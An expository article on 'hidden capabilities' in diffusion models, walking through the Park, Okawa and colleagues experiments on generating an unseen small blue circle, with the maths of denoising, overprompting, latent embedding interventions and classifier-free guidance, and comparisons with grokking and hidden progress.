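# Hidden capabilities in diffusion models: when interventions work before prompts do

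## How a diffusion model is told what to draw, and what counts as a hidden capability

A diffusion model is a neural network that makes images by starting from random noise and removing it a little at a time. Stable Diffusion, a well-known example, turns written requests into pictures. These models can often draw combinations of things that never appeared together in their training images, but they sometimes fail in ways that are hard to predict. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) tested Stable Diffusion 2.1 by asking for animals in unusual colours. The model drew lizards and goldfish well, but for pandas it changed the background or the lighting instead of the animal.

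In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) argued that a model can fail like this and still have the ability. They trained small diffusion models on pictures of coloured circles and found a period of training in which an ordinary request for an unseen combination failed, while an exaggerated request, or a change to the model's internal signals, produced the right picture. They called what the model has at that stage a hidden capability. Whether the name fits depends a good deal on how a request travels through the model and on what "capability" means.

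### Adding noise and taking it away

Training starts by spoiling a picture. In the recipe that Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out, one takes a training image $x_0$, draws random Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ of the same dimensions, picks a step $t$ between 1 and $T$, and mixes the two:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

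The numbers $\bar\alpha_t$ follow a schedule that falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0. At small $t$ the picture is slightly grainy; at $t = T$ it is noise for all practical purposes. (Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps, and under their schedule the last one leaves the original image at about 0.6 per cent of its strength.)

The network receives the noisy image $x_t$ and the step number $t$, and its job is to estimate the noise $\epsilon$. A conditional model also receives a conditioning vector $h$, the numbers that state what the picture should show. Training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to make the squared error small:

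$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,(x_0,h),\,\epsilon}\left\| \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, h) \right\|^2$$

The double bars denote the sum of the squared differences over all pixels, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over random steps, random noise and the training set's pairs of image and conditioning vector.

Many different clean images could have produced the same noisy one. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) explains that the network therefore minimises this loss by outputting the average of all the noise patterns that fit its input. Under heavy noise, the colour of a small circle may be nearly unreadable from the pixels, and the conditioning vector $h$ is then the main evidence of what the colour should be.

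If training never pairs a certain $h$ with an image, the average loss has no term for that $h$, so training never directly corrects the network's output for it. The image the model draws for that $h$ depends entirely on how the network generalizes from the other requests.

To generate an image, one runs the process in reverse. The starting point $x_T$ is pure noise. At each step the network estimates the noise, and the sampling procedure subtracts part of the estimate, rescales, and adds back a little fresh noise $z$:

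$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,h)\right) + \sigma_t z$$

Here $\alpha_t$ is the schedule's factor for a single step ($\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of these factors up to $t$), and $\sigma_t$ sets the amount of fresh noise, which is zero at the last step. Coarse structure appears first and detail later. The network receives the same $h$ at every step, so the request affects both. Park and colleagues used a continuous-time variant with a learned noise schedule, which works on the same principle.

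### Three places to act on a request

In the circle experiments, the conditioning vector consists of four numbers. Three give the colour as amounts of red, green and blue, and the fourth gives the size, so (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) in the colour slots means a dull blue. Okawa and colleagues had already used tuples of numbers instead of text because, when a model that takes text fails to combine two concepts, the fault may lie in the language component, which may not keep the concepts apart.

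Before the denoising network uses $h$, a small two-layer network converts it into an embedding, a longer list of numbers that the rest of the model can work with. In Park and colleagues' design, every residual block (a repeated unit of layers) has its own small embedding network. The denoising network is a U-Net, which shrinks the image through successive layers to a coarse grid, the bottleneck, then expands it back to full size. Text-to-image models follow the same outline with larger components. A text encoder turns the caption into an embedding, and cross-attention layers feed it into the U-Net.

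Along this route one can step in at three places while leaving the weights as training left them.

Naive prompting and overprompting both change the model's input vector, $h$. Naive prompting supplies the ordinary vector for the wanted image. Overprompting pushes the vector past its normal value, for instance to (0.2, 0.2, 0.8) when the blue circles in training centred on (0.4, 0.4, 0.6). Anyone who can set the model's input can do either.

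An intervention at the embedding changes the numbers that the embedding step outputs. Park and colleagues add a multiple of a "blue" vector there and subtract a multiple of a "large" one. They describe this as acting in activation space, but they build the vectors by embedding conditioning values, so it is classed here as an embedding intervention. Similarly, in *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models*, Aparicio Rodriguez, Miscouridou and Borovykh (2025) add a steering vector to the caption's embedding. They first fit that vector, with the model's weights frozen, to minimise the usual noise-prediction error on pictures of the target combination.

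The remaining place to intervene is the inner activations, the values the U-Net computes as it turns a noisy image into a noise estimate. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues also fit steering vectors for the U-Net's bottleneck. A caption's embedding stays the same throughout generation, but the bottleneck's values change from step to step, so a vector that works in one place may not have a counterpart in the other. Changing either the embedding or the inner activations counts as a latent intervention and requires access to the model's internals.

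### Classifier-free guidance

A more common way to make a model follow its request leaves all three places alone and works on the network's output. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, train a single network to do two jobs. For a random fraction of training examples they replace the condition with a blank marker, so the network learns to estimate noise both with a request and without one. During generation they run it both ways and exaggerate the difference. In the notation that Park and colleagues use, with $\varnothing$ for the blank condition,

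$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing) + w\left[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,h) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)\right]$$

With $w = 0$ the request has no effect, and with $w = 1$ the formula reduces to the ordinary conditional model. Above 1, according to the textbook account in *Generative Models* (2026), the model also moves away from what it would draw unprompted. Ho and Salimans write the formula as $(1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,h) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)$, so their $w = 0$ is the $w = 1$ above. This difference makes it easy to misread a reported guidance strength.

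Classifier-free guidance is named in contrast to an older method that used a separate image classifier to push each step towards pictures the classifier would label correctly. Ho and Salimans motivate their method with Bayes' rule, under which the ratio of an image's probability given the request to its probability without the request behaves like a classifier. Guidance favours images that this implicit classifier scores highly for the request. Ho and Salimans add that a real network's estimates are inexact, and that the guided estimate need not correspond to any actual classifier. Guidance usually improves individual pictures but reduces the variety among them.

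Overprompting changes the request to make it stronger, while guidance keeps the same request and multiplies its effect on the model's noise estimate. If an ordinary request for a small blue circle moves that estimate towards the wrong picture, guidance would presumably move it further in the same direction.

To train this way, Park and colleagues blanked the condition with probability 0.2. They filled the blank vector with −1 instead of the more usual zeros, because zeros were so close to colour values that the model might treat them as a colour.

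### Concepts, and combinations that training left out

To describe precisely what a model can combine, Park and colleagues assume that a fixed procedure $\mathcal{G}$ generates each training image from a short list of numbers $z$. Each entry in the list represents a concept, meaning one property of the image. For the circles, the concepts of interest are colour and size. Position also varies at random, but the conditioning vector omits it. The concepts must vary independently, so that colour can change while size stays the same, and $\mathcal{G}$ must be invertible, so that the values can be recovered from the image. Drawn circles easily meet these conditions, but photographs mostly do not, and Park and colleagues note that real concepts are often hierarchical or relational.

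Concept space is a coordinate system with one axis for each concept. With two colours and two sizes, the four kinds of circle (large red, large blue, small red and small blue) sit at the corners of a square. To place a model's outputs on this square, Park and colleagues train a classifier on pictures of known colour and size, apply it to images the model generates, and average the results into a point. Repeating this for successive checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) gives a path through the square.

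Some concepts show up more strongly in the pixels than others. The concept signal measures how strongly:

$$\sigma_i = \left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{G}(z)}{\partial z_i}\right|$$

In words, it is how much the image changes when the value of concept $i$ changes slightly and the others stay fixed. The experimenter can set this amount. For a strong colour signal, Park and colleagues centred red on (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) and blue on (0.1, 0.1, 0.9). For a weak one, they used (0.6, 0.4, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.4, 0.6), which are both close to grey. Going from red to blue changes a pixel's red and blue values by 0.8 in the first case and 0.2 in the second. Because the loss squares the error, drawing the wrong colour at a given noise level adds sixteen times as much loss under the strong signal. For size, the experimenter adjusts the difference between a large circle and a small one.

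If training omits one corner of the square, the model sees large red, large blue and small red circles, but never a small blue one. The small blue circle is then an unseen combination, because its values, small and blue, each appear in training but never together. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues state this condition more generally, requiring every value in the target to appear in the same role somewhere in the training set. A green circle would fail it, since no training image is green. Okawa and colleagues also measure how far a combination is from a given class by counting the concepts in which they differ. The small blue circle is one step from both large blue and small red.

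The training set gives the model no direct reason to take that one step, because every small circle in the set is red. A network that learned "small circles are red" would fit those pictures just as well as one that learned to treat colour and size separately, and the only way to distinguish the two is to request the missing corner.

### The 2024 definition of a capability

Park and colleagues define a capability one concept at a time. A model has the capability to alter a concept if, for any class it saw in training, it can produce the class that differs from it in that concept. For the circles, altering colour means getting from large red to large blue and back, which training covers, and from small red to small blue, which it does not. Altering size means getting from large red to small red and back, which training also covers, and from large blue to small blue, which it does not. So in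 this setup the model has both capabilities if it can produce a small blue circle, and neither if it cannot.

Park and colleagues deliberately leave open how the model must be asked, stating that the definition is "not dependent on the precise manner via which the model is prompted". The test can use a different conditioning vector from the one used in training, and it may change the embedding instead of the request. This wording allows for hidden capabilities. If they had required the ordinary conditioning vector, a model that failed under naive prompting would lack the capability by definition. Under their wording, a model may fail under naive prompting at a given checkpoint and still have the capability, because some intervention makes it draw the small blue circle.

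This broad definition sets no success rate, though Park and colleagues mark the 50 per cent point in their plots. It also doesn't limit how much an intervention may help, which leads to the dispute over whether interventions reveal an ability or supply it. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty by measuring reachability, the share of images that show the target combination under a stated method of control. By this measure, a hidden capability is a gap between high reachability under an intervention and low reachability under naive prompting on the same checkpoint. Researchers can agree on the size of the gap and still disagree about whether the model had the ability before the intervention.

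Earlier toy experiments could not have found such a gap, because they tested models only with ordinary prompts. Okawa and colleagues trained models on circles and triangles, and combinations missing from the training data appeared late. Blue shapes one step from the training classes appeared at about the 20th pass through the data, and the one two steps away appeared quite suddenly at about the 40th. Their curves don't show whether the model became able to draw that last shape when it appeared, or had been able to for some time before an ordinary prompt could produce it.

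## The small blue circle experiment of 2024

Park and colleagues, five researchers at Harvard, NTT Research and the University of Michigan, tested whether a model gains an ability before an ordinary prompt can bring it out. This requires trying to get the same picture from the same network in more than one way at the same point in its training. In their experiment, published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, they saved checkpoints of each model as it trained on three kinds of circle. They then tried to generate the missing fourth kind, a small blue circle, from those checkpoints using naive prompting, overprompting and a latent intervention.

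### The circles, the network and the classifier

A short program drew 2,048 images for each of the three training classes (large red, large blue and small red), 6,144 in all. Each 32-by-32-pixel image shows one circle at a random position. Colour and size vary a little within a class. In one version of the data, a red circle has a red value between 0.7 and 0.9, and green and blue values between 0.1 and 0.3. The conditioning vector gives the network the exact colour and size values used to draw each image.

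In the weak-signal data, the centres of red and blue are only 0.2 apart in their red and blue values. If each value could still vary by 0.1 in either direction, the two colours would meet in the middle. The small red class would then include circles that were almost blue, and a network could produce the missing combination by going only slightly beyond its examples. Park and colleagues therefore reduced the variation in proportion to the distance between the two centres. Under that rule, the values vary by only about 0.03 in the weak-signal data, and the bluest circle in training has a blue value of about 0.63, compared with 0.6 for the average blue circle. Some of the exaggerated prompts use blue values far above 0.63.

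The denoising network is a U-Net that works at three resolutions, with 64, 128 and 256 channels, and has an attention layer at the bottleneck that lets distant parts of the image affect one another. Each training run takes 20,000 gradient steps (adjustments of the weights, each based on a batch of images) and lasts about 20 minutes on a single Nvidia A100. Because the runs are short, Park and colleagues could test different settings, including batch sizes from 32 to 256, learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.001 and between 100 and 400 denoising steps. They saw no qualitative change in the results.

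The classifier that scores the images has separate outputs for colour and size. Park and colleagues trained it on 4,096 images per class, varying the colours and sizes as widely as they could without letting the classes overlap. It classified every held-out test image correctly. The wide range of training images should make it accept a vivid blue circle as readily as a dull one, which matters because an exaggerated prompt may well produce a more vivid blue than the one originally requested.

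To place a point in concept space, Park and colleagues average the classifier's confidence over 32 generated images from each of five runs, each with its own random data and starting weights. A point halfway between red and blue might therefore come from a mixture of clearly red and clearly blue circles, or from purple ones that the classifier can't classify confidently. For overprompting, they report joint accuracy, which counts an image as a success only if both its colour and its size are right.

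### The drift towards a training class, and the turn

Early in training, a request for a small blue circle produces something close to a class from the training set. Which class it is depends on the concept signals. When size has the stronger signal, the outputs drift towards small red circles, with the right size and the wrong colour. When colour has the stronger signal, they drift towards large blue ones. Park and colleagues call this concept memorization. (Their text and their plots number these two classes in opposite ways, so a reader who goes by the labels alone can get the direction backwards. The plots, with colour on the horizontal axis, agree with the description here.)

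The name could suggest that the network reproduces individual training pictures, but the experiment doesn't test for that. It shows only that outputs for an unseen request resemble a neighbouring class.

The direction of the drift makes sense given what training corrects first. When the two colours are very similar, errors in colour add little to the loss, so the network learns to draw the right size while the colour numbers in the request still have little effect. At that stage, little keeps a request for "small" and a faint "blue" from producing a small red circle, the only kind of small circle in training. Training did cover large red and large blue circles, and under a weak colour signal the outputs for both also reach the correct size before the correct colour.

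Models also learn faster when the concept signal is stronger. Park and colleagues define the speed of learning as one divided by the number of gradient steps it takes to reach 80 per cent accuracy on the small blue circle. Speed rose when they widened the contrast between red and blue in one series of runs, and when they widened the difference between large and small in another. Because accuracy is measured on the unseen combination under an ordinary request, this speed reflects both the time to acquire the ability and any further time before a naive prompt can use it.

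The more unequal the signals are, the further the path through concept space drifts. With a very weak colour signal, it runs nearly all the way to the small red corner, and the small blue circle appears correspondingly late.

The outputs first head towards small red, then suddenly turn and start moving along the colour axis towards small blue. Most of the pictures are still wrong at the turn. Park and colleagues plotted the loss and accuracy of one run next to its path, and the turn is easy to see in concept space but not in either curve. They give no numerical rule for where a turn begins, so "suddenly" here describes how the plots look.

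To describe the shape of these paths they wrote down a small set of equations. Let $z_1$ be the colour of the outputs (0 for red, 1 for blue) and $z_2$ their size (0 for large, 1 for small). When size has the stronger signal, the equations amount to

$$\frac{dz_1}{dt} = \frac{1}{a}\bigl(d(t) - z_1\bigr), \qquad \frac{dz_2}{dt} = a\,(1 - z_2), \qquad d(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(t-\hat t)}}$$

The number $a$ depends on the difference between the two concept signals, and $\hat t$ is the time at which the network learns colour. Size moves towards "small" from the start. Colour moves towards a target, $d(t)$, that stays near red until about $\hat t$ and then switches to blue. (The published formula attaches its two cases to the opposite conditions, which doesn't fit the starting targets given alongside it. The version above follows the starting targets.)

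With $a = 2$, $\hat t = 10$ and a start at (0, 0), the outputs are at about (0.00, 1.00), the small red corner, at $t = 3$. They reach (0.21, 1.00) at $t = 10$ and (0.92, 1.00), close to small blue, at $t = 16$. The path goes up, pauses, and goes right, much like the measured paths, but it turns because $d(t)$ contains a switch. The equations summarize the geometry well but don't explain why a real network should behave as though its target had changed.

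Adding background colour as a third concept gave similar results. Park and colleagues trained on one base combination and the three that differ from it in a single concept, then tested the remaining four. The trajectory of one test combination first followed the training class that shared its two strongest concepts, then curved away. But generalization was less reliable. In a setting where size had the strongest signal, naive prompting still failed on two of the four test combinations after 80,000 gradient steps, four times as many as in the ordinary runs.

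### Three ways of asking for the same circle

Park and colleagues compared the methods on a training setup with a weak colour signal, the one whose path lies second closest to the small red corner. Its outputs for the missing combination tend to be the right size already but the wrong colour, so both interventions mostly add blue.

In their example, the naive prompt is the ordinary dull blue, (0.4, 0.4, 0.6), together with the value for a small circle.

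For overprompting, Park and colleagues tried five colour values, scored the images from each, and reported the best joint accuracy of the five. The first value is the same dull blue. The other four raise the blue component to 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95 and lower red and green by as much as blue rises, so the last is (0.05, 0.05, 0.95). They describe this as pushing the request further along the direction from red to blue, but it also lowers the green component, which is about 0.4 for both red and blue circles in this training set. The request therefore moves towards a pure blue that differs from the training colours in more than one respect. The change is also large, since the last prompt adds 0.35 to the blue component, while red and blue differ in that component by only 0.2.

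The naive prompt is one of the five attempts, so overprompting can't score worse than naive prompting on the same checkpoint, except through chance differences between the sampled images. The informative results are therefore the size of the improvement and when in training it appears.

For the latent intervention, let $h$ now stand for the embedding of the ordinary request. Park and colleagues compute

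$$h' = h + \alpha\,h_{\text{blue}} - \beta\,h_{\text{large}}$$

and have the model generate the image from $h'$. They tried 0.1, 1, 2 and 4 for $\alpha$, and 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for $\beta$, which makes sixteen combinations of strengths.

To get $h_{\text{blue}}$, they first embed a very vivid blue, (0.05, 0.05, 0.95), and treat the result as a direction, $b$. Then they project $h$ onto that direction, which means keeping only the part of $h$ that lies along $b$:

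$$h_{\text{blue}} = \frac{h \cdot b}{b \cdot b}\,b$$

They obtain $h_{\text{large}}$ in the same way, from a direction $l$ that comes from embedding a size value of 0.7.

Real embeddings have many dimensions, but two are enough to follow the arithmetic. Suppose the request has the embedding $h = (2, 1)$, the blue direction is $b = (3, 4)$ and the large direction is $l = (2, -1)$. Then $h \cdot b = 10$ and $b \cdot b = 25$, so $h_{\text{blue}} = 0.4 \times (3, 4) = (1.2, 1.6)$. For size, $h \cdot l = 3$ and $l \cdot l = 5$, so $h_{\text{large}} = 0.6 \times (2, -1) = (1.2, -0.6)$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$,

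$$h' = (2, 1) + (1.2, 1.6) - (0.6, -0.3) = (2.6, 2.9)$$

The embedding's component along the blue direction rises from 2 to 3.88, and its component along the large direction falls from about 1.34 to 1.03. Removing half of $h_{\text{large}}$ would by itself have lowered the second component to 0.67. It is higher because $b$ and $l$ aren't perpendicular in this example, so adding blue also adds back a little "large". Such interference is presumably one reason to try a grid of strengths.

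Because $h_{\text{blue}}$ is a projection, its size depends on how much of the blue direction $b$ is already in $h$. If the request's embedding had no component along $b$, $h_{\text{blue}}$ would be zero and changing $\alpha$ would have no effect. The intervention therefore multiplies something the ordinary request's embedding already contains, which is a narrower operation than adding a fixed "blue" vector from outside. However, $b$ is the embedding of one vivid blue rather than the difference between a blue embedding and a red one, so it may also include features that all embeddings share, and amplifying it could strengthen more than colour.

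The two interventions act at different places in the model, but they aren't fully independent tests. The latent intervention takes its direction from the same extreme colour that ends the list of overprompts, and that colour passes through the same embedding network.

### What worked, and when

Park and colleagues compared the three methods on five training runs. Under naive prompting, some runs reached nearly 100 per cent accuracy on the small blue circle after about 8,000 gradient steps, and the others did not reach that level. Under overprompting and the latent intervention, the runs consistently produced small blue circles from about 6,000 steps.

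In the runs where the ordinary prompt eventually worked, it did so about 2,000 steps after the interventions, a tenth of the full training time. In the other runs it never worked, so the full lag is unknown. A checkpoint taken from one of those runs after step 6,000 would fail the standard test but draw the right picture when asked for a bluer blue.

Park and colleagues also plotted the standard deviation of accuracy across seeds (the random numbers that fix each run's data and starting weights), which is large for naive prompting and small for both interventions. Luck in training seems to have a large effect on whether a network responds properly to the ordinary request, but little effect on when the interventions begin to work. On the concept-space paths, the point where success under the interventions reaches 50 per cent falls at the turn, both in plots covering four starting seeds and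 in plots covering different strengths of colour signal. Park and colleagues infer that the ability itself appears at the turn, and they go on to test this with classifier-free guidance and by swapping embedding networks between checkpoints.

Before around 6,000 steps, the interventions fail too. This rules out the least interesting explanation for their later success, that a strong enough push towards blue would produce a blue circle from any network at any stage. Something about the network has to change first, but the experiment alone doesn't show what.

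Naive prompting gets one attempt per checkpoint, overprompting gets five and the latent intervention gets sixteen. Taking the best of several noisy scores inflates a method's result somewhat. (Park and colleagues state that they took the maximum for overprompting. They mention only the sweep for the grid of intervention strengths, though presumably they took the maximum there too.) But the effect is too small to explain these results. If each of the sixteen settings really succeeded 5 per cent of the time, and each score came from 32 images, the best of the sixteen would average about 13 per cent, far below what the interventions achieved.

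Park and colleagues used only five runs and state that they did no tests of statistical significance because most of their conclusions were qualitative. This seems acceptable for the main contrast, because the interventions succeed reliably while naive prompting often fails on the same networks. The finer claims have weaker support. The claim that the two interventions take "approximately the same number of gradient steps" is a judgement from curves, and five runs are too few to give a good estimate of how often naive prompting fails permanently.

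The finding had already appeared in outline at a workshop of ICML, another machine-learning conference. *Hidden Learning Dynamics of Capability Before Behavior in Diffusion Models* (Park, Okawa and colleagues, 2024) reported that a diffusion model can acquire the capability to combine concepts "long before" it shows the behaviour, and that the model's path through concept space pinpoints when it acquires the capability. NeurIPS listed the later paper as *Capability v.s. Behavior in Compositional Generalization*, but its authors afterwards changed the title to the one about hidden capabilities.

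The workshop version also suggested looking for the ability by measuring embedding disentanglement. A representation is disentangled to the extent that separate directions in it correspond to separate concepts, so that changing the requested colour moves the embedding in one direction and changing the requested size moves it in another. One could compute a disentanglement score from the embeddings alone, without generating images or choosing an intervention strength. The score would be weaker evidence of the ability, though, because the U-Net can fail to draw the combination even when the embedding keeps colour and size apart. The NeurIPS paper's evidence for hidden capabilities is mainly generated images of small blue circles.

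## The view that the ability appears suddenly and prompting catches up

Park and colleagues explain the gap between their interventions and ordinary prompts by dividing training into two phases. In the first phase, at the sudden turn in concept space, the network learns to treat colour and size as separate concepts, and so gains the ability to draw a small blue circle. An ordinary prompt still produces the wrong picture because the network hasn't yet learned to connect the numbers in the prompt to the internal representations that control colour and size. In the second phase, it learns this connection, which Park and colleagues describe as an alignment between the input and the representations, and ordinary prompts start to work.

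This view would account for the main results. Before the turn, every method fails because the model doesn't have the ability. Just after it, the connection between the prompt and the ability is still too weak for a dull blue to work, but an exaggerated blue does. The latent intervention works because it strengthens the blue part of the embedding after the model has converted the prompt. If some runs don't complete the alignment within 20,000 steps, that would also explain why naive prompting never works in them.

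### The phase-transition claim

Park and colleagues' numbered hypothesis is that generative models have hidden capabilities that are "learned suddenly and consistently during training", and that naive prompting may fail to bring them out. They also make a stronger claim, that concept learning is "a well-controlled phase transition in model capability", while the point at which a fixed kind of prompt can elicit the capability "can be arbitrarily delayed", for example by the level of the concept signal. In the abstract that NeurIPS published, they presented a version of this stronger claim as the hypothesis they were testing, but in the retitled paper it comes at the end of the discussion.

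In physics, a phase transition is an abrupt change in a system's state as some condition passes a critical value, as when water freezes. Park and colleagues seem to use the term more loosely, for an ability that appears abruptly and at a time that doesn't depend on the network's random starting weights. They argue mainly from timing, since both interventions start to work at about the same step in every run, though both use the embedding of the same extreme blue.

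The match with the turn in concept space is better evidence, because it compares two different measurements. The turn is visible in images the model generates from the ordinary prompt, while the success of the interventions is measured on images it generates when someone changes the prompt or its embedding. The procedure doesn't force the two to coincide, but they do across seeds and signal strengths.

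If this held more widely, researchers could tell that a model had gained an ability by watching its wrong answers change direction. Park and colleagues suggest that this could replace some of the testing of generative models, which often still requires human judges. They already reason this way in their three-concept experiment. Naive prompting failed on some combinations, but they inferred from the sharp turns alone that the model had gained the ability to combine background colour with the other concepts.

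The claim about arbitrary delay has less support. Some runs never responded to the ordinary prompt, so the delay can be long, but it's less clear that the concept signal controls it. A weaker colour signal makes ordinary prompting succeed later, but that delay includes the time it takes to reach the turn. Showing that a weak signal lengthens the alignment phase in particular would require timing both the interventions and the ordinary prompt at several signal strengths, and the paper's step-by-step comparison of the methods covers only one.

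### Turning up the guidance

If the model acquired the ability gradually, an ordinary prompt for a small blue circle might already move the outputs slightly towards blue before the sharp turn, and amplifying the prompt's effect with classifier-free guidance might make this visible. Park and colleagues reasoned that, in that case, the turn should disappear as they increased the guidance.

At each plotted guidance strength, the outputs still moved toward the memorized class and then turned, and the turn was perhaps more pronounced than without guidance. Guidance became effective only after the turn.

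This fits the two-phase view, but guidance can only amplify what the request already does. If the ordinary request yields small red circles before the turn, more guidance should only make them more reliable, whether or not the network has a hidden ability to draw blue ones. So the test is evidence only against the possibility that the ordinary request was already pushing the output towards blue before the turn, but too weakly. It can't detect the kind of ability the hypothesis proposes, which the ordinary request doesn't engage.

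### Swapping the embedding network

If the second phase consists of aligning the input, then the part of the model that reads the input should be what is lacking just after the turn. Park and colleagues tested this by combining two checkpoints from the same run. They took the embedding network from the end of training and put it into an earlier checkpoint. The rest of the U-Net stayed as it was at the earlier step. They then gave this hybrid the ordinary request for a small blue circle. (Because the swap replaces some of the weights, it isn't a latent intervention.)

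If the hybrid draws the circle, the earlier U-Net could already use a well-formed embedding, and the only obstacle was converting the request into one. In some of the five runs, but not the others, the hybrid started to work at around the same step as overprompting and the latent intervention.

Park and colleagues state this result more strongly in their main text than in their appendix. In the main text, they write that the swap works when the final checkpoint responds to naive prompting, and that the second phase therefore "primarily involves aligning the input space". In the appendix, they report that the swap worked for some seeds but not others, and conclude only that the embedding network and the U-Net might have separate roles in some runs.

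The two statements may be compatible. If a run never learned to respond to the ordinary request, its embedding network presumably wouldn't help an earlier checkpoint, so the swap may have failed in exactly those runs. But the appendix doesn't report the swap results separately for those runs. For now, the swap supports the alignment account in some runs and leaves the rest unexplained.

The appendix also differs slightly from the main text on what the network has learned by the turn. According to the main text, the network has already separated colour from size and lacks only the connection to the input. In the appendix, Park and colleagues suggest that the embedding network does the separating, and that this takes many more steps than the U-Net needs to learn to use separated concepts. The hidden capability would then belong to the U-Net, which could draw a small blue circle if it received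 an embedding that kept "small" and "blue" apart. The embedding-disentanglement score they suggested in their workshop paper could show when the separation appears in the embedding.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a similar transplant on language models. They studied Pythia, a family of models with many saved checkpoints, at five sizes and with ten random seeds for each size. For a task such as continuing a repeated string, they found the first checkpoint at which a model gave the right answer. They then imposed that checkpoint's attention patterns, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier part of the text, on the checkpoint just before it. Transplanting the patterns of 16 attention heads (the components that compute them) recovered most of the improvement.

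In both experiments, a model can lack only one component that an ability requires. Baherwani and colleagues say the model gains the ability when it first answers correctly, and they call the attention patterns a bottleneck. Park and colleagues would say that the model already had a hidden capability before then.

The language models also learned the task at very different times depending on the seed, and some of the smaller ones never learned it. This doesn't necessarily contradict the claim that a capability appears at the same time regardless of the starting weights, because Baherwani and colleagues measured when the models answered ordinary prompts correctly, and that timing also varied with the seed in the diffusion models. A closer comparison would be to transplant the patterns into much earlier checkpoints and check whether they start to help at the same step in every run.

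### An equation with a moving target

Park and colleagues' equations for the drift and the turn contain a colour target, $d(t)$, that moves from the memorized class to the true one along a logistic curve. The target is halfway there at $\hat t$, when the model is supposed to learn colour. The outputs follow the target with a lag that depends on $a$.

This lag resembles the delay in the two-phase view. The outputs get halfway to blue about 1.7 time units after the target does when $a = 2$, and about 5.7 time units after when $a = 8$. Since $a$ depends on the difference between the two concept signals, one could say that the model learns colour at $\hat t$ and that its outputs catch up later when the signals are more unequal.

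But the lag comes from the form of the equations. Park and colleagues proposed a sliding target to capture turns they had already seen in the paths, so the simulated turn isn't further evidence that something switches inside the network. No measurement of the network corresponds to $d(t)$. The equations describe the average colour and size of the outputs under the ordinary request. They have no term for the embedding, overprompting or anything else that would distinguish having an ability from showing it.

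A sharp corner in concept space needn't mean a fast change, because the plot has no time axis. If the target in the equations took ten times as long to slide from red to blue, and started correspondingly later, the outputs would still reach the right size before the right colour, and the path would look almost the same. The corner appears because size is nearly complete before colour begins to change. The evidence of speed is in the plots of accuracy against gradient steps, where the interventions go from failing to working reliably at around step 6,000.

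A mechanism would have to explain why the network's response to colour changes when it does. Lubana et al. (2024), in *The Concept Percolation Hypothesis*, proposed one for a different setting, in which they trained networks on an artificial language with strict grammatical rules and found precise phases in the learning. Their explanation draws on percolation, the study of how connections spread through a network of points. As random links are added between points, the clusters stay small until the number of links passes a threshold, and then one cluster quickly grows to include a large share of the points. An ability that depended on such a cluster could appear abruptly even though each link added very little. Lubana et al. describe the theory as qualitative, and nobody seems to have tested it on the circles.

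### Grokking and hidden progress

Researchers had already seen delayed generalization in grokking, where a network fits its training data early and generalizes only much later. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add pairs of numbers modulo 113, as on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 plus 20 makes 7. The network soon got the 30 per cent of pairs used in training right but did badly on the rest. Its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent only after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

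Nanda and colleagues worked out the algorithm in the finished network. It converts the two numbers $a$ and $b$ into sines and cosines at a few frequencies, combines them, and scores each possible answer $c$ by adding up terms of the form

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}\,(a+b-c)\right)$$

Each term is largest when $c$ is the correct sum. Once the researchers knew which frequencies mattered, they could remove all the others from earlier checkpoints and measure how well the network performed. This measure improved continuously before the jump in accuracy. The jump came after the network had learned the general mechanism, while weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, was removing the memorized answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, still gives this account of grokking.

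So a network that is grokking also has a working mechanism before an ordinary test reveals it. In the last stage of grokking, the network removes memorized answers that interfere with the general method, whereas on the two-phase view, the diffusion model's last step is to connect its input to representations it already has. Interference might also play a part in the circles, since a learned association between "small" and "red" would compete with a faint request for blue, and a stronger request might overcome it. Park and colleagues' timing results alone don't separate these possibilities, but the embedding swap suggests that in at least some runs, the problem is in how the model converts the request.

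Park and colleagues distinguish their finding from grokking in two ways, one of which is the kind of test. In modular addition, the unseen pairs are a random sample from the same set as the training pairs, while the small blue circle comes from a corner of concept space that training leaves out entirely. This makes the circle a harder test of whether the network has separated its concepts.

The other is the pace of learning inside the network, where they contrast their result with "hidden progress". The term comes from *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022), which trained networks on a puzzle called sparse parity. The input is a string of, say, 50 values, each +1 or −1, and the correct answer is the product of three of them. The network has to discover which three. Knowing two of them doesn't help predict the answer, because the unknown third is equally likely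 to flip the sign or leave it unchanged. Accuracy therefore stays near chance for a long time and then rises sharply.

Barak and colleagues argued against the idea that training searches blindly until it happens on the right three. A blind search would sometimes get lucky early, but they saw no early successes in a million random trials. They also measured how far the weights had moved from their starting values, and found steady progress during the long plateau in accuracy. In a simplified network they could analyse exactly, they proved that training spends almost all of its time with an error of at least 49 per cent, then improves quickly.

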